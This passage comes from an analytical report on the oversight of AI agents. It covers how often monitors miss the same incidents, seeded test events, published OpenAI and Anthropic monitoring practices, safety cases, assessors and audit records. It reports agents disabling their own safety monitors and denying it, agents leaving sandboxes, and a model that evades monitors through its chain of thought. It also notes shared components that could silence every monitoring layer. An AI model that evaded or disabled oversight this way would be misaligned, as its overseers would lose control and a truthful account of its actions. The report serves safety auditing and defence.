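The two detectors together found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different incidents, so the estimate implies that four escaped both. The developer could say that it detects 92% of incidents.

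If there are also 50 incidents that neither detector can see, perhaps because no sensor records them, A still finds 40, B still finds 30, and the overlap is still 24. The two lists are unchanged, so the estimate stays at 50 and the developer cannot tell from them that it is wrong. The true total is 100, and the developer has detected only 46% of the incidents.

Less extreme blind spots also bias the estimate. Suppose each detector can find 10% of the 50 hard incidents, independently. On average, A now finds 45 incidents, B finds 35, and 24.5 are on both lists. The estimated total rises only to about 64, so the developer would think it had found 86% of incidents when it had found about 56%. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some events are hard for both detectors, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total smaller.

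If A and B are good at finding different kinds of incident, they will overlap less and the formula will overestimate the total instead. But positive correlation is the safer assumption for two AI monitors, so the developer should take an estimate of dozens of incidents missed by both seriously, but not be reassured by an estimate of four, since there may be many more.

The method also requires staff to remove false alarms and recognise when two reports describe the same incident, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face a week after the attack on them had ended. Each detector must also find incidents without help from the other. If analysts search for an incident because monitor A flagged it, and then add it to list B, the overlap is not evidence of what B would have found on its own. A better second list would come from people or records that do not depend on the first detector, such as reports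 from outside companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their monitors

In offline monitoring, an AI model reads transcripts of agents' actions after they have happened and flags suspicious ones, some of which go to human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined how AI companies measure this monitoring. It found published information from only OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's system was overall.

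OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged on their own. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. Suppose employees flagged 30 real incidents and the monitor flagged the same 30 plus ten more. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 40 × 30 / 30 = 40 incidents, which would suggest that the monitor missed none. The estimate would still be 40 if there had also been 500 subtler incidents that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed.

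Anthropic tested its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. It reported how often the monitors flagged them, but not how many flagged transcripts got through later filters and reached a person. If monitors flagged 95% of synthetic attacks, filters sent 60% of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognised 80% of the attacks they saw, the company would detect about 46% of the attacks.

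GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring system sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for.

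Both companies have since disclosed more about coverage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company expanded its monitoring during a two-week pause in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company's offline monitoring now covers "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment of its own coverage applies only to its most-used internal platform, while OpenAI claims to cover "most" deployment settings. None of these statements gives the separate fractions that GovAI asked for.

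Anthropic says that human reviews almost always happen within a week, and within a few days early in a deployment. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

These figures describe only events that a monitor flagged. The Office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its incidents in evaluations happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Leaving out incidents like this one makes the average delay look too short. With seeded events, the developer can avoid this problem by counting each undetected event as a delay longer than the whole test.

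GovAI's questions about human review remain the least well answered. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The company's filters presumably select transcripts for review much better than a random draw would, but human review depends almost entirely on that selection. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summarisation and human review steps. OpenAI has listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers at either company.

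Outside testers have done more to test the monitors themselves. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test one monitor from each company, though both were tools for approving agents' actions rather than offline monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

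One reason for the gap may be limited reviewer time. If 300 seeded events reached human review at Anthropic, they would take up six weeks of its reviewers' usual output, and 3,000 would take up more than a year. A developer can run thousands of events through its automated stages and far fewer through its reviewers, but it should choose the reviewers' events from those that the earlier stages passed on. A tired reviewer would probably dismiss an event that a monitor barely flagged. If the reviewers see only clear-cut cases, multiplying their hit rate by the monitor's will overstate the share of events that the two detect together.

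### What seeded events cannot show

A developer can plant only the events that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Tests of monitors can miss failures in the same way, especially if one team writes both the monitors' instructions and the planted events, because an event the team overlooks will be missing from both. A developer can ask people who have not seen the instructions to write the events, and add real incidents from other companies, but the upper bounds in the table above still apply only to the kinds of event tested.

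Seeded events may also be easier to spot than real ones. In Yang's data, each action came with a description written by a person, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave the answer away, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. A developer's own tests could contain similar clues, such as a file with "test" in its name or a decoy credential that no real project would use. If all five layers pick up the same clue, the joint miss rate will be misleadingly low. One check is to mix seeded transcripts with ordinary ones and ask someone who did not write them to pick out the seeded ones. If that person can do it without looking for harmful behaviour, the events need revising.

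People and AI models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think seeded events probably overstate real detection. Staff who know a drill is due this week will read alerts more carefully. Unannounced tests reduce this problem, but if seeded events are much more common than real ones, staff may stay more watchful than they otherwise would, or start to assume that every strange alert is a drill. The developer should at least require them to treat every alert as real until someone confirms that it is not.

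Agents are harder to test because AI models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. An agent that does nothing wrong in a test might still misbehave in real work. Synthetic transcripts avoid this problem because the developer writes the harmful action into the record. But they only show how the monitors respond to that record, not whether a real agent taking the same action would have left the same evidence.

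## What developers disclose and what auditors can check

Outsiders can judge the results of these tests only if the developer shares them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI claims "defense in depth with multiple layers of protection". It says that if one layer fails, others help to prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. These layers include sandboxes, monitoring, training that makes models behave as intended, and controls on what models can access. Most of them prevent harm rather than detect it, so a reader can't take the number of layers as the number of monitors.

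The layers also depend on the type of event. OpenAI relies on the model's own refusals, classifiers and later detection to counter people who try to misuse its GPT-6 Astra model for hacking. It relies on a separate monitoring system, which it has described in more detail, for agents that break rules on their own initiative.

### Four layers in a row

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four monitoring layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The table draws on the fuller description in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and on press coverage of the post.

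| OpenAI's name | What it does |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| Layer 1 | An AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Layer 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence |
| Layer 3 | For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records |

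Each layer passes suspicious cases to the next, so a case reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. The four layers therefore work as one detector and do not back one another up.

If each of four successive stages forwards 95% of the real incidents that reach it, about 81% of incidents (0.95^4) reach a person and the system misses the other 19%. A reader who mistook the stages for independent monitors would multiply their 5% miss rates and conclude that the system misses one incident in 160,000.

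OpenAI has good reasons for this design. The early layers are cheap to run, and the later ones remove false alarms. Keeping computing costs down matters because the August version of the monitoring already added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But the design gives up some of the benefit of diversity. The network logs in Layer 3 could reveal an action that the transcript left out, but Layer 3 never checks them if the transcript looks harmless, because it examines only cases that earlier layers have flagged. OpenAI's other security tools might still detect the action.

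OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the probes miss 10% of incidents, this sample only reduces the share that never reaches Layer 1 to 9.5%. It is more useful for estimating how many incidents the probes miss. If Layer 1 finds three incidents in the sample, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged activity, plus any that Layer 1 would also miss.

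OpenAI sends all activity from reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, and from its staff's use of the coding agent Codex, straight to Layer 1, skipping the probes. This removes one stage where an incident could be missed, but it makes detection depend more heavily on the model in Layer 1.

### Shared parts that OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the company now monitors all outside use of the model that involves tools, with a system that "parallels our internal setup". The overview does not list the parts that the two systems share or give a joint miss rate. If the external system is largely a copy of the internal one, it extends coverage to more users but probably has the same blind spots.

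The overview does disclose a problem with the chain of thought, which many monitors read. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to write incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that Astra breaks fewer security restrictions than Sol overall, and that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Still, a less informative chain of thought weakens every monitor that reads it, so an auditor should ask how well each monitor works without it.

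In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any of its research workloads. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The delay occurs because OpenAI uses stored copies of earlier answers to these checks to handle the volume of requests.

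Every layer that relies on Control Room to stop an agent shares that dependency. But if Control Room goes down, the models it covers can't produce any more output, so the agents would stop instead of running unwatched, and researchers would notice immediately. This is much better than what happens when the alert router fails in the invented developer's system. Failures would be more dangerous if Control Room kept running but a stop request got lost or specified the wrong job.

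Control Room also acts only after a person or system decides to intervene, so it would not have corrected the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that the underlying research process may keep running after the model has stopped. A script that an agent had already started might therefore continue. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has not published independent performance results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts led to a stop.

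OpenAI has published one result for its monitoring as a whole. It replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. If the breach began with the first confirmed disclosure of data, the alert would have come by about 22:38 UTC on 9 July. This result is more specific than the company's claim in August, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also had the benefit of hindsight, and a single replay gives no joint miss rate.

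### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's statements about coverage and human review, described earlier, concern how much it monitors more than how its monitors depend on one another. Its older safety case sketches, published in 2024, address that dependence more directly. They describe a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Its developer can't rule out that the model could undermine monitoring or deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities. The developer therefore can't treat a lack of alerts and a low test score as separate evidence of safety, because one deceptive model could produce both.

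Google DeepMind plans two lines of defence against misaligned models. Training and oversight should make the model safe, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if that fails. The plan thus claims that monitoring is independent of training. This is a reasonable aim, since a monitor can work even if the model misbehaves, as long as the model can't disable it. Having two lines of defence doesn't establish whether two monitors within the second line would miss the same events.

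### Safety cases and lines of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. The argument starts with a claim, such as "an agent in this sandbox can't attack another company without staff stopping it", and divides it into smaller claims that tests, designs or records can support.

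According to Raj, OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research workload in which agents use its models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes a 29 September post in which OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The post recommends training that does not reward cheating, stronger containment, live monitoring that can page staff and pause a run automatically, and transcripts stored where nobody can alter them. These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply once a model is in use.

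A safety case can overstate safety by counting two dependent monitors as separate evidence. Suppose one run in 100 contains serious misbehaviour, and each of two monitors misses 10% of such runs and never raises a false alarm. Both monitors stay silent on a particular run. The probability that the run contains misbehaviour anyway is:

(1% × joint miss rate) / (1% × joint miss rate + 99%)

| How the monitors' misses are related | Joint miss rate | Misbehaviour despite two silent monitors |
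|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1 run in about 9,900 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 5% | 1 run in about 2,000 |
| Identical | 10% | 1 run in about 990 |

The middle row roughly matches the overlap Yang found between two AI judges. At that overlap, assuming independence in a safety case would understate the remaining risk by a factor of five, even if each monitor's miss rate were correct. In the last row, the lack of an alert from the second monitor provides no additional evidence.

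In *Multi-legged arguments*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) applied the same reasoning to whole arguments. An engineer might support one claim about a system with two "legs" of evidence, such as test results and a mathematical analysis of the design. They compared this to building a system from diverse parts, since the second leg is there in case the first rests on a false assumption. The second leg helps less if the two are likely to be wrong together.

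The beta-factor model also applies here. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound, and half of that chance comes from an assumption they share (for example, that the transcripts are complete), the chance that both are unsound is about 5.3%. It would be 1% if the legs were independent.

The evidence about two monitors can share a flaw even if the monitors fail independently. For example, if one team tests both monitors on the same set of seeded events, and those events are too easy to detect, the team will underestimate both miss rates. An auditor who looked only for shared equipment would not find this flaw.

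OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence about a model's behaviour: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that recognises when it is being tested could hide bad behaviour in both the fixed tests and the audits. Monitoring real work avoids that problem but depends on the records and on what the monitors can recognise. The three sources together should therefore provide stronger evidence than any one of them, but weaker evidence than three independent sources would.

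A similar dependency appears in the plan of Apollo Research, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will examine. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If the second claim is false, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence for the first, so an assessor has to settle whether the reasoning is detectable before giving that record much weight.

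### What outside assessors have seen

Four companies gave METR non-public information about their monitoring for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact information or withdraw silently.

The first of these terms protects METR's conclusions. The right to withdraw silently makes the report a less useful picture of the industry, because readers can't tell whether a company with worse monitoring left before publication. Redaction is less of a problem if the assessor can state what kind of evidence is missing and how that affects the conclusions.

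In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and access to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This should let METR look for shared dependencies that public documents leave out, at least in that run.

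Apollo's terms with OpenAI are unusually clear about what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

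The rule about conversations could prevent an assessor from publishing important evidence about detection. The records of 27 June may show that staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue, but the reason may be known only to the people on call. They might tell an assessor that the same reasoning would have led them to dismiss alerts from every other monitor.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's first assessment is also small, with a team of six for four months. It might be enough to trace the dependencies for a few serious events, but probably not for every workload.

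### What the law requires

Developers' legal duties concern incidents and risk management more than the design of monitoring. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if it poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents.

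These deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, so an incident that every monitor misses never triggers one. Anthropic's earliest evaluation incident went unnoticed for about three months. After a similar delay, a developer could still meet its deadline by reporting promptly once it found out, so meeting the deadline is little evidence of how well a developer detects incidents.

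SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not require an audit. The EU Code calls for independent external evaluators in many cases. Neither text defines independence between monitors. An evaluator is "independent" if they are sufficiently separate from the company, so a company could satisfy a requirement for an independent evaluator even if its five monitors all used one alert router and did not provide two independent detection layers.

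Auditors can still use the laws as a starting point. OpenAI's governance framework covers models regulated under both the California law and the EU's AI Act, and in some cases it extends to internal use, where a model might circumvent oversight. An auditor could ask which monitors would detect such circumvention and what those monitors have in common. OpenAI has also said that its new outside assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of safety controls.

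### Five documents an auditor would need

An auditor who wanted to check a claim of independent monitoring would need five sets of records.

| Document | What it would help the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Dependency map | Which components, accounts, models or teams can stop several layers |
| Coverage by workload | Which layers run on which models and tasks |
| Periods when layers were off | Whether agents worked while some monitors were not running |
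| Joint test results | How often the layers miss the same seeded event |
| Alert histories | Whether alerts reached someone who made the right decision in time |

The dependency map should cover the six stages from capture to response and list each component's name, its owner, and who can change it. For OpenAI's monitoring, it would show whether Layers 1 and 2 use the same model, whether either uses the same model as the agent, and which alerts go to the same staff.

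OpenAI has published an outline of its monitoring coverage. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that it includes every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. An auditor would need a number in place of "most". If the monitors together miss 1% of events where they run, but 5% of events happen in workloads they don't cover, the overall miss rate is about 6%. Most of those misses come from the uncovered workloads, so better monitors elsewhere would lower the rate only slightly.

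Monitors can also be off in workloads they are supposed to cover. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), on 3 October a coding agent turned off alerts meant for the security team after OpenAI had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

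The second agent's denial shows why an auditor should not rely on any agent's or staff member's account of when monitoring was running. The list of periods when it was off should come from records of configuration changes, checked against gaps in the monitors' heartbeats and the list of jobs that ran. Control Room's job numbers could help because each job that used a model should have a matching monitoring record. A missing record would show a gap even if nobody noticed it at the time.

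The joint test results should include the full joint-miss table and the definition of a hit. The auditor should also choose some of the test events, since the developer may have tuned its monitors on the ones it wrote.

Alert histories should include every serious alert, its time, who received it, what they decided and why. Dismissed alerts matter most because they can reveal a mistaken rule that would defeat several monitors. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. Such reports can describe a failure in useful detail, but an auditor can't calculate a rate from cases the company selected. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI,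 ITPro reports. The six reports and the 80 alleged incidents may be based on very different definitions, and only a full history would allow a comparison.

These documents are most useful together. If two monitors often miss the same events in joint tests even though the dependency map shows no shared dependencies, the auditor should look for causes that the map can't show, such as events that are hard for both to detect. If the tests look good but the alert history contains no alerts from one monitor for several months, that monitor may have been off.

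### Publication or confidential review

Developers have a strong security reason not to publish all of this. A dependency map would show an attacker which component to disable first, and a list of missed seeded events would show what the monitors can't detect. AI agents might also find this information by searching the internet, and future models may train on it. Publishing the seeded events would also spoil them as tests.

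Confidential review avoids most of these risks, but readers then have to trust that the assessor had enough access and judged well. The developer often supplies the records and decides how long the assessor can stay. The findings can also go out of date when the developer changes a shared component or deploys a more capable model, and outsiders may not know about the change.

The security objection is much weaker for some information. An attacker gains little from learning that monitors covered 97% of an agent's work last quarter, or that one of them was off for 40 hours in March. An attacker also gains little from a joint miss rate if the developer publishes it with the number and general type of test events but not the events themselves. OpenAI has already disclosed that it sends on 5% of unflagged activity and that Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a model, both more specific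 than a coverage figure.

A developer could publish its monitors' coverage, the past periods when they were off, their joint miss rates and their response times, and give an outside assessor the dependency map, individual test results and alert histories. The assessor could publish a verdict for each event and cause of failure without naming the components. If one component could silence every layer, the assessor could first give the developer a fixed time to repair it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The assessor could then publish the finding even if the repair was unfinished.
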